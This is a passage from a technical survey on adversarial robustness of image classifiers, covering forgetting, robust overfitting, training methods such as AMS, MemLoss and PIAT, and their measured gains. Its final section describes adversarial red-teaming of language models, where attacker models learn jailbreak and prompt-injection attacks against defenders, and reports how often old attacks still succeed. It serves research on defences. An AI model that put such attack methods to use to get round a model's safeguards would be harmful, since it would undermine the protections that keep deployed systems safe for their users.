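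Standard adversarial training does not meet these conditions. Its attacker searches for a separate perturbation for each image instead of training a network. Its classifiers are deep and usually use ReLU, which the proof excludes because it is not smooth. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training samples, divided by the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, 50,000³/3,072 is about 40 billion hidden units, ignoring constant factors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, still lists as an open question when adversarial games converge and when they cycle.

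## Training methods that preserve earlier robustness, and what their gains show

Several training methods reuse network versions, adversarial examples or parameter values from earlier epochs. On CIFAR-10, most of them raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 4 percentage points. Their designers credit the gains to less forgetting or steadier training, but softer training targets and averaged parameters could explain much of the improvement. Training again on old adversarial examples is the most direct remedy for forgetting, but it helps least of these methods.

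### AMS: matching earlier versions of the network

After finding that networks forget saved adversarial examples, Wang and Ding designed a remedy called Adaptive Multi-teacher Self-distillation (AMS). Distillation trains one network to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the "teacher". In AMS the teachers are earlier versions of the network itself. The training program saves the parameters every 20 epochs. It attacks the current network as usual and then runs every saved network on the altered image x′. The loss is

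L(θ, x′, y) + λ · Σⱼ vⱼ · KL( pⱼ(x′) ‖ p(x′) )

where p(x′) is the current network's list of class probabilities and pⱼ(x′) is the list from saved network j. The weight vⱼ is the probability that network j gives to the correct class, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all saved networks. The setting λ is 0.5.

If three saved networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, so the current network mostly follows the one that was most confident in the right answer. Wang and Ding introduced the weights to keep the saved networks' mistakes out of training, but they do this only in part. If the probabilities were 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the weights would be the same, and the current network would follow the saved networks just as strongly on an image that all of them got wrong. Between epochs 21 and 40 only one saved network exists,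 so its weight is 100% on every image.

AMS trains the network to respond to the newest perturbations as its earlier versions would, and doesn't use old perturbations. With cross-entropy as the main loss, this is equivalent to softening the labels. The cross-entropy and the AMS term together have the same gradient as 1.5 times the cross-entropy against a mixed label, which is two-thirds the correct class and one-third the weighted average of the saved earlier versions' outputs. If that average gives the correct class a probability of 0.4, the target for the correct class is 0.67 + 0.13 = 0.80 instead of 1.

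### MemLoss: reusing the last epoch's adversarial examples

*MemLoss* keeps the adversarial examples themselves. It adds a term to the TRADES loss for x″, the adversarial example made from the same image one epoch earlier:

β′ · (1 − p(x″)_y) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x″) )

Here p(x″)_y is the probability the current network gives to the correct class on the old example. The divergence is small when the network's outputs on the old example and the clean image are similar, and the factor in front gives more weight to old examples that the network now gets wrong. With β′ = 2, a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.2, and a probability of 0.2 gives a weight of 1.6. The TRADES penalty on the new adversarial example has a weight of 5.

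The method stores every example from the previous epoch, including those that fooled the network at the time. A large weight can therefore mean that the network has forgotten an example or that it never learned it. Mahdi and colleagues also tried the term without the weighting factor and got a robust accuracy of 48.60% instead of 48.87%. The two runs also used different penalty strengths, so this small difference is weak evidence of the factor's effect.

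### PIAT: keeping part of each epoch's movement

Liu and colleagues act on the parameters instead of the loss. In Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training (PIAT), the program trains as usual for an epoch and then blends the result with the parameters from before:

θ′ₙ = λ · θ′ₙ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · θₙ, with λ = (n + 1)/(n + 10)

In this formula, θₙ is the parameters at the end of epoch n, and θ′ₙ₋₁ is the blend from the epoch before. Training continues from θ′ₙ. Epoch n started from θ′ₙ₋₁, so the blend keeps 9/(n + 10) of the epoch's total change in the parameters and undoes the rest. That share is 82% after epoch 1, 45% after epoch 10, 13% after epoch 60 and 7% after epoch 120.

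Liu and colleagues keep λ small early on, when the network has learned little worth preserving and a large λ would slow it down. They raise it later to stop the decision boundary from becoming too complicated. They prove that when λ is close to 1, the blended network's predictions stay closer to the previous epoch's than the unblended network's do. Any sufficiently small step has this effect, whether the full step would have helped or harmed robustness.

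Ordinary weight averaging is similar, but it keeps the running average of the parameters in a separate copy used only for testing. Training continues from the unaveraged parameters, so the network being trained forgets just as much as it would without the copy.

### Gains and baselines

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Where a paper distinguishes a run's best epoch from its final one, the table uses the best.

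| Method | Added to | Network | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMS | PGD training | PreActResNet-18 | 47.70% | 51.63% |
| AMS | TRADES | PreActResNet-18 | 49.11% | 51.22% |
| AMS | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.00% | 54.31% |
| AMS | Training with a million generated images | WideResNet-34-10 | 63.31% | 63.97% |
| MemLoss | TRADES | ResNet-18 | 48.84% | 49.79% |
| PIAT | PGD training | WideResNet-32-10 | 47.78% | 48.35% |
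| PIAT | TRADES | WideResNet-32-10 | 50.38% | 53.73% |

The smallest gains are close to the noise. If two networks disagree on 15% of the 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 0.4 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. AMS's gain of 0.66 points with generated images is less than two standard errors. Its gains with a million generated images were 0.26 points on CIFAR-100, 0.76 on TinyImageNet and 1.42 on SVHN. All four gains are positive, so chance is a less likely explanation for the whole set.

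Weak baselines are a bigger problem. On SVHN, a small network reaches 51.29% under AutoAttack with PIAT and an extra penalty, 51.58% with MemLoss and 52.64% with AMS. The figures their papers give for TRADES alone vary much more, at 46.59%, 49.65% and 41.56% respectively. AMS therefore seems to add 11 points and MemLoss only 2, although the finished networks are about equally robust. Under PGD-20, Wang and Ding's AMS run also beat its own TRADES baseline by only 0.22 points on this dataset.

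PIAT's gain on TRADES needs similar caution. The method raises TRADES from 50.38% to 53.73%, but Wang and Ding quote 53.00% for plain TRADES and 53.76% for TRADES with weight averaging, both on a network with two more layers. Liu and colleagues do not test PIAT against weight averaging, which is the obvious comparison. PIAT's gain on PGD training also depends heavily on the attack, at 4.03 points under PGD-20 but only 0.57 under AutoAttack.

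For ResNet-18, Liu and colleagues combined PIAT with NMSE, a penalty on differences between the clean and attacked class scores after both are scaled to the same length. The combination raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 46.33% to 48.80% at the best epoch, and from 41.36% to 47.97% at the end of training. NMSE without PIAT reached only 46.60%, so PIAT's parameter blending probably contributed most of the gain. Clean accuracy at the best epoch fell from 84.28% to 80.96%.

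On CIFAR-100, MemLoss raised clean accuracy from 54.26% to 56.81% and robust accuracy from 21.98% to 24.24%. On CIFAR-10, its gain in robust accuracy nearly disappeared at other perturbation budgets. The gain was 0.33 points at 12/255 and 0.15 points for an L2 budget of 128/255, though clean accuracy still rose by 3.0 and 1.4 points.

### What the methods cost

PIAT adds little overhead, because it needs only one extra copy of the parameters and one blending step per epoch. MemLoss runs no additional attacks, but it has to store an altered copy of the training set, which takes about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 at four bytes per value. It also needs an extra pass through the network for each batch, a small addition to the ten passes the attack takes.

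AMS costs more because every saved network has to process every altered image. Wang and Ding report these figures for a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10:

| Epochs between saves | Saved networks | Memory | Training time | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 854 MB | 23.1 hours | 51.32% |
| 20 | 10 | 427 MB | 17.6 hours | 51.22% |
| 30 | 6 | 256 MB | 15.8 hours | 50.97% |
| 50 | 4 | 171 MB | 13.0 hours | 51.04% |

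The paper gives no time for training without AMS. The trend in the table suggests roughly 11 to 12 hours, so saving every 20 epochs, the default, probably makes training about 50% longer. Saving every 50 epochs adds far less time and loses only 0.18 points.

### Methods borrowed from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of networks that learn a sequence of tasks, and it has produced many remedies for catastrophic forgetting. Wang and Ding added several of them to PGD training on CIFAR-10, with PreActResNet-18:

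| Method | What it preserves | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.29% | 47.70% |
| Experience Replay (ER) | Old adversarial examples | 82.72% | 47.81% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | Old examples and the network's outputs on them | 82.78% | 48.02% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) | Parameters that mattered for earlier stages | 83.21% | 49.53% |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | Outputs of the previous saved network on new examples | 83.84% | 50.45% |
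| AMS, equal weights | Outputs of all saved networks on new examples | 85.66% | 50.31% |
| AMS | The same, weighted by confidence in the correct class | 84.45% | 51.63% |

ER and DER are replay methods, which mix stored examples into later batches. Replay directly addresses the forgetting of stored adversarial examples, and here the methods could store 500,000 of them, ten for each training image. Yet ER raised accuracy by only 0.11 points and DER by 0.32. Of two more elaborate replay methods, one raised accuracy by 0.41 points and the other lowered it by 0.59. With TRADES instead of PGD training, replay added at most 1.01 points, compared with 1.57 for LwF and 2.11 for AMS.

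DER and LwF both train the network to match earlier outputs, DER on old adversarial examples and LwF on new ones. LwF gained more than eight times as much, apparently because it gave the network a better target for the current attack, not because of training on earlier attacks. The two methods also differ in other ways, including how they measure a mismatch, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

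The table also gives little evidence that a long memory matters. LwF follows a single saved network and achieves 70% of AMS's gain, while AMS with equal weights follows up to nine saved networks and does no better than LwF. The rest of the full method's gain comes from using the correct label to weight the saved networks.

### Less forgetting, or smoother training?

AMS reduces forgetting on Wang and Ding's own measure. When they repeated the test with saved adversarial examples on networks trained with AMS, the finished networks misclassified far fewer of them. The table shows the average error over the five stages for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

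| Dataset | Without AMS | With AMS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.5% | 6.5% |
| SVHN | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 24.4% | 16.3% |

The improvement is greatest for recent examples. On CIFAR-10, AMS cut the error from 9.8% to 1.8% on examples from the last stage, but only from 11.6% to 7.5% on examples from the first.

This test favours any method that makes the network change less. It appears to use examples that each network resisted during its own training, so the two columns are based on different images and perturbations. A network frozen at epoch 40 would score 100% on every example saved afterwards, but it would be no more robust than it was at epoch 40. AMS clearly does more than freeze the network, since robust accuracy rises. But smoother training could explain both the lower forgetting and the higher accuracy, in which case the accuracy gain wouldn't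 be caused by the reduced forgetting.

Softer targets are a plausible common cause of these gains. Training a network to be completely certain about an ambiguous image pushes it to bend its decision boundary around that image. Earlier networks give such images less certain outputs, so the mixed label in AMS is softer. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports a similar benefit without matching any earlier output. Its method lowers the target for the correct class in proportion to how often the network misclassified the image during the first 90 epochs. On CIFAR-10 with a large network, this raised the accuracy of PGD training under a strong adaptive attack from 51.80% to 54.03%. Softening every label by the same average amount reached only 51.99%, so the benefit depends on which labels are softened.

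Averaging parameters also helps, without changing what the network forgets in training. On WideResNet-34-10, averaging added 0.76 points to TRADES, compared with 1.31 for AMS. AMS could still have a benefit beyond averaging, because it added 1.19 points to a run that already used adversarial weight perturbation. That method trains for low loss under small changes to the parameters, so it has a related smoothing effect.

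Reduced forgetting could still explain MemLoss's gains, since the method does train on old perturbations. Using one past epoch worked better than using several, which fits this explanation if perturbations quickly lose their relevance. That result fits less well with Wang and Ding's original CIFAR-10 test, where the network had forgotten old and recent examples about equally often. A simpler possibility is that a second adversarial example of each image adds variety, which would help whether the example came from the previous epoch or from a second attack on the current network. *MemLoss* mentions more varied attacks as a likely benefit but does not compare the two sources.

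The evidence that PIAT reduces forgetting is indirect. With PIAT, robust accuracy fluctuated less from epoch to epoch, and in the example with concentric circles the decision boundary moved less during a sudden drop in robustness. Liu and colleagues did not count the samples that lost robustness, with or without PIAT.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The most useful control for AMS would replace the network's own earlier versions with those of a twin, a network trained separately from a different random seed. The twin's saved versions would be about as accurate and as uncertain at each epoch, so they would soften the labels just as much, but they would not preserve what this particular network had learned. Networks trained from different seeds do learn differently. Lee and Chung trained ten this way with standard adversarial training, and the results were inconsistent on 31% of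 the CIFAR-10 training images.

A full comparison would train the same network in several ways, with the same schedule, attack and number of epochs:

| Training | Preserves the network's own past | Softens the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | no |
| Matching its own earlier versions | yes | yes |
| Matching a twin's earlier versions | no | yes |
| Replaying its own old adversarial examples with the original labels | yes | no |
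| Adding a second new adversarial example per image | no | no |

If less forgetting causes the gain, matching the network's own past should beat matching the twin's, and replay should beat training on the second new example. If the two methods in each pair did equally well, softer targets or more varied attacks would better explain the gain. Testing an averaged copy of the standard run's parameters would also show how much averaging achieves without changing the training run.

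Each run would need a count of lost samples among the training and test images, with the same attack and test epochs for all networks. Saved adversarial examples alone wouldn't be enough, since each network would have its own set. The expected differences are around one point or less, so every row would need several random seeds and AutoAttack on the full test set. With ResNet-18 and five seeds, this would take 25 training runs. AMS's timings suggest 11 to 18 hours per run, or two to three weeks in total on similar hardware if the runs are done one after another.

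### Does forgetting cause robust overfitting?

AMS also reduces robust overfitting. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 53.29% at the best epoch to 50.01% at the end of training, a drop of 3.28 points. With AMS, it fell from 55.59% to 55.01%, a drop of 0.58 points. Under AutoAttack, AMS reduced the drop from 2.74 points to 0.65. Wang and Ding conjecture that forgetting partly causes robust overfitting, but leave the question to future work.

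The conjecture is true by definition if it concerns test images, because a net fall in robust test accuracy means that some test images have lost their robustness. It is informative only if it means that the network forgets how to resist earlier perturbations of the training images, and that this makes it less robust on new images. If so, forgetting should increase when robust overfitting begins, and remedies that preserve nothing from earlier in training should not work.

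#### An attack too weak for the training

The timing of robust overfitting is hard to reconcile with this version. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a cut in the learning rate. Without a cut, robust overfitting did not appear by the end of training. Whenever they cut the rate, it followed immediately, and larger cuts made it worse. But a lower learning rate means smaller steps, which should make the network forget less.

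They also saved training examples that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested them on networks from epoch 150 onwards. These later networks classified fewer than 25% of the examples correctly without a cut, but most of them correctly after one, so the network was getting better at old training perturbations while its robustness on test images declined. The test leaves out examples the network already resisted at epoch 60, so it cannot measure how many of those the network later forgot.

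Wang and colleagues explain robust overfitting as a loss of balance between training and attack. Suppose the attack adds faint dog-like features to a photograph of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. After the learning rate is cut, the network can fit such examples one by one, and it learns to classify images with those features as cats. But real dogs have these features too, so an attacker can now make the network misclassify a test image of a dog as a cat by strengthening its dog-like features. If this explanation is right, errors that misclassify cats as dogs in training before the cut should predict an increase in test errors that misclassify dogs as cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation grew after the cut and was almost absent when the learning rate was not cut.

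Their remedy, ReBAT, combines a smaller cut in the learning rate with a loss that keeps the network's outputs close to those of its running average. ReBAT resembles AMS with a single teacher, though their explanation does not involve forgetting. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18.

| Training | Best epoch | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% |
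| PGD with a penalty on memorised labels | 50.12% | 49.09% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% |

Weight averaging improves the best epoch but hardly reduces the later decline, because the average eventually follows the network as it deteriorates. ReBAT comes within half a point of AMS's 51.63% from an almost identical baseline. Wang and colleagues also reduced robust overfitting without adding any memory of earlier epochs, by strengthening the attack after the learning-rate cut, for example from 8/255 to 12/255.

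#### Memorised labels

The penalty in the third row comes from a 2021 study of memorisation by Dong and colleagues. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and found that TRADES could still reach almost 100% robust training accuracy, while PGD training failed to converge. Networks are therefore large enough to memorise any label for all the perturbed versions of an image that an attack can produce. Dong and colleagues argue that networks also memorise correct labels, though to a lesser degree. Some images naturally lie close to the decision boundary, and a label that gives one class a probability of 1 is wrong, or at least too confident, for their adversarial examples.

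Their method discourages overconfident predictions by using a running average of each image's past predictions as an extra target. Its success supports the label-based explanation, but the method also carries information from earlier epochs, as AMS does. Neither method on its own can show whether it helps that the target is soft or that it comes from earlier epochs.

#### Hard and unlearnable images

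Two studies trace the loss of robustness to particular training images. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, test robustness began to fall when the learning rate was cut, just as the network started to fit the 10,000 hardest training images. Its accuracy on the easiest 10,000 did not change. Removing the hard images from training raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the same number of easy ones lowered it to 49.71%.

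The network seems only to memorize the hardest images. It could reach 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest when they were in the training set, but it scored 0% on them when they were left out. Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave a robust test accuracy of 8.68%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. These results suggest that test robustness declines because the network learns images that it would be better not to learn. Learning them could still make the network forget something useful, but keeping every old training example robust would not fix the decline.

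Lee and Chung reached a similar conclusion by studying images that networks of a given design consistently fail to learn robustly. They built CIFAR-10 training sets containing between 0% and 20% of such images. Robust overfitting in ResNet-18 got worse as their share increased. When a student network was trained with a teacher that was uncertain about these images, its test robustness stayed stable even at 20%. The student never reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set because it left some of these images unlearned.

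Their comparison of teachers is also the best available substitute for the twin experiment. Across five distillation methods, students of a teacher that was uncertain about the unlearnable images lost an average of 0.53 points between their best and final epochs, while students of a confident teacher lost 7.23. The uncertain teacher was a separate network with no record of the student's earlier training, yet the drop was about as small as with AMS. Fixing robust overfitting therefore doesn't require preserving what the network learned earlier.

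Lee and Chung trained a student network using an earlier run of the same network as the teacher. The student overfitted less when the teacher came from that run's most robust epoch, but more when it came from the last epoch. AMS may work partly because its saved networks come from a run that hasn't yet overfitted.

#### Forgetting on purpose

FOMO, a method from 2024, alternates between giving a random subset of the network's weights new starting values and training the network again. This improves robustness and reduces how much of it is lost between the best epoch and the final one. If losing earlier learning were the main cause of robust overfitting, the resets should make it worse. The result is evidence against that conjecture but doesn't refute it, because a network can soon regain its robustness on the same images after a reset, and the lost weights may mostly have stored memorised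 details.

Replay offers a more direct test. Wang and Ding report only one robust accuracy for each replay method, from its best epoch, and ran the retest with saved examples only for AMS. The same replay runs could show whether the networks forgot fewer training perturbations and whether their test robustness still fell after the learning-rate cut. If forgetting dropped sharply but test robustness still fell by around three points, forgetting of training perturbations could not be an important cause of the decline.

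## Robustness lost when a model is updated or the attack changes

Samples can also lose their robustness after a training run ends, when a developer replaces the model with a better one or trains it further in response to a newly published attack.

### Robustness negative flips

Angioni and colleagues studied replacing an old model with a new one, using the robustness negative flips defined earlier. These are samples that withstand an attack on the old model but not a fresh attack on the new one.

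Angioni and colleagues took seven CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and attacked each on the same 2,000 test images, using 50 steps of APGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The models differ in architecture and training method. One comes from Rice and colleagues, another used pretraining, and the most robust one learned from extra unlabelled images. Robust accuracy ranged from 55.85% to 63.30%. Angioni and colleagues then treated every pair of models as a possible update. Even when the new model was more robust overall, the update lost robustness on 2% to 6% of the images.

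The published rates and accuracies also give the number of images gained and lost:

| Old model | New model | Robust accuracy | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | With pretraining | 58.45% → 59.35% | 126 | 144 |
| Least robust | With pretraining | 55.85% → 59.35% | 108 | 178 |
| Least robust | With unlabelled images | 55.85% → 63.30% | 65 | 214 |

In the top row, robust accuracy rises by 0.9 points, but 126 of the 1,169 images (10.8%) that were robust under the old model are no longer robust. If the two models' failures were unrelated, about 475 images would have lost robustness, so the models mostly fail on the same images.

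This is the cleanest published measure of lost samples because it counts losses separately from gains, runs a new attack on each model and uses unaltered test images. The main remaining risk is that APGD missed some of the old model's errors.

These flips are not forgetting, however, because the new model did not start from the old one's parameters and so never had the old model's robustness. Lee and Chung found that even networks of the same design disagree on many images when they start from different random seeds. Two epochs of one run, by contrast, are two states of the same network, but Angioni and colleagues did not apply their measure to them. The 10.8% is close to the share of saved examples that Wang and Ding's network forgot, but the similarity may well be a coincidence.

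### RCAT

To reduce the flips, Angioni and colleagues propose robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT). It starts from the new model and trains it for 12 more epochs on this loss:

max { γ·L(f(x′), y) + α·D(f(x′), f_new(x′)) + β·1[f_old is correct on x′]·D(f(x′), f_old(x′)) }

The maximum is over the perturbation ball, f is the model in training, and D is half the squared distance between two models' raw class scores. The α term keeps f close to the new model everywhere. The β term pulls f towards the old model wherever the old model classifies the altered image correctly. The three weights add up to 1.

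Angioni and colleagues compared RCAT with two simpler methods on ten model updates. These had the most flips among the updates that improved both clean and robust accuracy. Positive-congruent training (PCT) copies the old model's outputs on unaltered images, and PCAT does the same on adversarial examples. The table shows the average change in percentage points compared with simply switching to the new model.

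| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | +4.62 | −15.14 | +11.05 |
| PCAT | +2.59 | −4.38 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | +1.62 | −0.29 | −0.18 |

RCAT is the only method that reduced the flips on average, and only from 4.93% to 4.75%, a difference of fewer than four images in 2,000. The rate rose in three of the ten updates, once from 4% to 5%. The experiment did not include a run that trained the new model for 12 more epochs without the β term, so even the small average improvement may not come from that term.

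The β term gives limited protection because it checks and copies the old model at only one point in the ball, the one the current attack found. Training also uses one-step FGSM with a random start, while the test attack uses 50 steps.

Angioni and colleagues prove that limiting flips does not slow the statistical rate of learning. As the number of training samples n grows, the model's loss approaches the best loss possible under that limit, with the usual error proportional to 1/√n. The basic proof assumes that the old model is independent of the training data, which is doubtful when both models learned from CIFAR-10. It also does not establish how many flips remain with 40,000 training images.

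### From weak attacks to strong ones

Robustness can also change when a network continues training against a different attack. Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, trained networks in a series of lessons. Lesson 0 used unaltered images, and lesson k used PGD with k steps of size ε/k. A lesson ended once accuracy under all the attacks so far had not improved for ten epochs.

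On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, a ResNet-50 reached almost 100% accuracy under six-step and seven-step PGD after lesson 7. By lesson 9, its accuracy under the six-step attack had fallen below 10%. The budget stayed the same throughout, so solving the inner maximisation during training in lesson 9 would have prevented this drop.

The network was probably never robust on most of these images, since two years later Rice and colleagues reached only 61.0% robust accuracy on SVHN, even at the smaller budget of 8/255. The network may have learned to recognise the pattern that each attack leaves. Six steps of 2/255 usually change a pixel value by 0, 4, 8 or 12 units of 1/255 in either direction, while nine steps of 1.33/255 usually change it by about 1.3, 4, 6.7, 9.3 or 12. A network that relies on such patterns has to relearn them for each lesson. In that case it forgot perturbations, as in the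 sign-flip theorem, and few of the images were lost samples.

Cai and colleagues countered the forgetting with mixed batches, which contain equal shares of examples from every attack strength up to the current one. The table shows results for ResNet-50. "Weaker attacks" means PGD with up to seven steps on CIFAR-10 and up to ten on SVHN, the range used in training. "All attacks" adds PGD with up to 100 steps and two other kinds of attack. A sample counts as correct only if every attack in the group fails.

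| Training | CIFAR-10, weaker attacks | CIFAR-10, all attacks | SVHN, weaker attacks | SVHN, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.78% | 45.39% | 19.59% | 19.59% |
| Lessons | 67.48% | 41.09% | 10.72% | 0.00% |
| Lessons with mixed batches | 73.36% | 2.85% | 79.02% | 0.43% |

Training on mixed batches restored accuracy under the weaker attacks, raising it from 10.72% to 79.02% on SVHN. But the resulting networks had learned only the attacks they were trained on. They failed almost completely against stronger ones, and on CIFAR-10 they did far worse than networks that had forgotten earlier attacks.

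The full method also rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels before classification, which raised accuracy under all attacks to 65.93% on CIFAR-10 and 75.66% on SVHN. These figures are probably too high, because rounding removes most of the gradient information that gradient attacks use. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence. If accurate, their best CIFAR-10 result, 69.27% with a larger network, would still be within five points of the RobustBench leader.

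### New types of attack

The losses are easier to interpret when the attacks differ in kind, because one attack can then produce perturbations that the next cannot. Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against four attacks in sequence. They trained for 100 epochs against an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, then for 10 epochs each against a spatial attack that distorts the image's geometry, an L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, and an attack that shifts colours. The table shows the results when each stage used only the newest attack.

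| After training against | L2 | Spatial | L∞ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% |
| Spatial | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% |
| L∞ | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% |
| Colour | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% |

Ten epochs of spatial training lowered accuracy under the L2 attack from 69.70% to 45.45%. The network now misclassified at least 35% of the test images it had previously classified correctly under that attack. The next training stage removed most of the spatial robustness the network had just gained. Accuracy under the spatial attack fell from 54.50% to 11.17%, so the network misclassified at least 79% of the images it had previously classified correctly under this attack.

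Training against the L∞ attack brought accuracy against L2 attacks back up to 70.53%, even though that stage included no L2 attacks. How much a network forgets therefore depends on how closely the new attack resembles the old ones.

#### Replay of earlier attacks

Dai and colleagues also tested two ways of bringing back earlier attacks. One runs every known attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss. The other picks one attack for each batch, favoring those that currently cause more errors. Both make new perturbations against the current network, whereas the replay methods Wang and Ding tested reused stored images. The table gives accuracy after all four stages. The last column counts only images that the network classifies correctly under every attack.

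| Training | L2 | Spatial | L∞ | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 61.58% | 25.77% | 27.43% | 69.26% | 19.20% |
| One attack per batch | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 29.44% |
| One attack per batch, with penalty | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% |
| Worst attack per image | 66.21% | 57.53% | 37.77% | 69.32% | 36.02% |

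Replay raised accuracy under all four attacks from 2.49% to between 29% and 36%. Replaying stored examples within a single training run had added only 0.11 points under AutoAttack. The difference makes sense because ordinary adversarial training keeps searching the ball that contains its earlier perturbations, whereas training only on colour shifts does not revisit spatial distortions.

Running every attack on each image worked best, but the last stage took 8.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for one attack per batch and 3.4 hours with the penalty added.

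#### A penalty on changes in the output

The penalty in the table is called adversarial L2 regularisation. It adds to the training loss

λ · (1/m) Σᵢ max ‖h(x′ᵢ) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

where m is the number of training images, h(x) is the network's list of raw class scores and x′ᵢ ranges over the images that the attack in use can produce. It resembles the TRADES penalty but measures a straight-line distance between scores instead of a divergence between probabilities.

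Dai and colleagues derive it from a bound on the difference between a network's losses under two attacks:

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (average of A₁(x) + A₂(x)) + D

Here A₁(x) and A₂(x) are the furthest each attack can move the scores for image x, M is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, a network that does well under one will also do well under the other.

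The bound motivates the penalty but does not guarantee that it works. When training uses only the newest attack, the penalty reduces only that attack's term, and the older attack may still change the scores a lot. The bound also requires a loss that has an upper limit and changes gradually with the scores, but cross-entropy has no fixed upper limit, and a count of errors changes in jumps.

The penalty reduced forgetting. With it, spatial training lowered L2 accuracy by 7.6 points instead of 24.3, and L∞ training lowered spatial accuracy by 14.2 points instead of 43.3. Part of the benefit came before the attack changed, because after the initial L2 training the network with the penalty already had 48.23% accuracy under the spatial attack, compared with 2.08% without it, and so had less to learn later. Clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower with the penalty.

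Replay was still needed with the penalty. When the model trained on only the newest attack in each stage, spatial accuracy ended at 25.77% even with the penalty applied. Penalising the effect of random noise instead, which takes less compute, helped in the initial training but often hurt in later stages.

Training a new network against all four attacks from the start reached 37.44% under all four, compared with 34.92% for the sequence with one attack per batch and the penalty. Training the new network took 61 hours, while the whole sequence took 27. Training from scratch also gave better results than adapting an existing network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

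### Repeated rounds with language models

Developers face a similar sequence when they train language models to resist red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model break its rules. In recent work, the attacker is often a second language model. The two models train in alternation, and the attacker's prompts change as the defender learns to refuse them.

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement of whether old attacks work on a later version of the model. Their attacker rewrites harmful requests, and a separate model judges whether the defender's answers are safe. They saved 4,000 successful attacks from around training step 100 and ran them on the final defender from the same run. Of these attacks, 24.5% worked when the defender had trained only on new attacks, compared with 7.3% when replayed attacks made up a third of each training batch.

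Replay therefore left fewer old attacks working, but the 24.5% is not a rate of forgetting, because every saved attack had worked when Yu and colleagues saved it. Some may have worked throughout the run, while others may have stopped working for a time and then succeeded again. Running the same 4,000 prompts on defenders from intermediate steps would separate the two groups. Each result also comes from a single run tested on its own saved attacks, and the two sets of attacks may have differed in difficulty.

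The paper's formal definition of forgetting has the same limitation. For attacks that succeeded at step t₀, it takes the average of

(success rate at step t) − (success rate at step t₀)

and counts a large enough increase as forgetting. An attack that always worked at t₀ cannot increase its success rate. Prompts that the defender refused at t₀ are not in the set at all, although they are the closest equivalent of the adversarial examples that Wang and Ding saved.

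The replay pool drops such prompts too. For each attack, it counts the replays in which the attack worked (s) and failed (f), and estimates the danger as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). A new attack starts with s = 1 and f = 0, for an estimate of 0.67. Both counts shrink by 10% each round so that older results count for less. If the attack fails once in each of the next two rounds, the estimate drops to 0.49 and then 0.38. After enough trials, the pool deletes attacks with estimates below 0.45, including this one, so later replays will not test whether it has started working again.

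Yu and colleagues also tested defenders against attackers from earlier rounds, which wrote new prompts for the test. No more than 1.88% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 1.56% to 3.44% when attacker and defender came from the same round. This is good evidence that the defender kept its general resistance to earlier attackers, at least with replay. But the absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. On one benchmark, attacks on the same defender succeeded 6.8% of the time under the judge used in training and 25.7% under each of two other judges.

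OpenAI has done this kind of training on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time. The attacker specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working, such as web pages or emails. In a smaller controlled run, the defender's robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily.

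Wallace and colleagues checked for forgetting in the attacker rather than the defender. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender, old or new, so the attacker had kept its earlier skills. They also replayed attacks from the attacker's training on several OpenAI models. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. This shows overall progress, but like the totals for image classifiers, it could hide individual prompts that an earlier model resisted and a later one did not.

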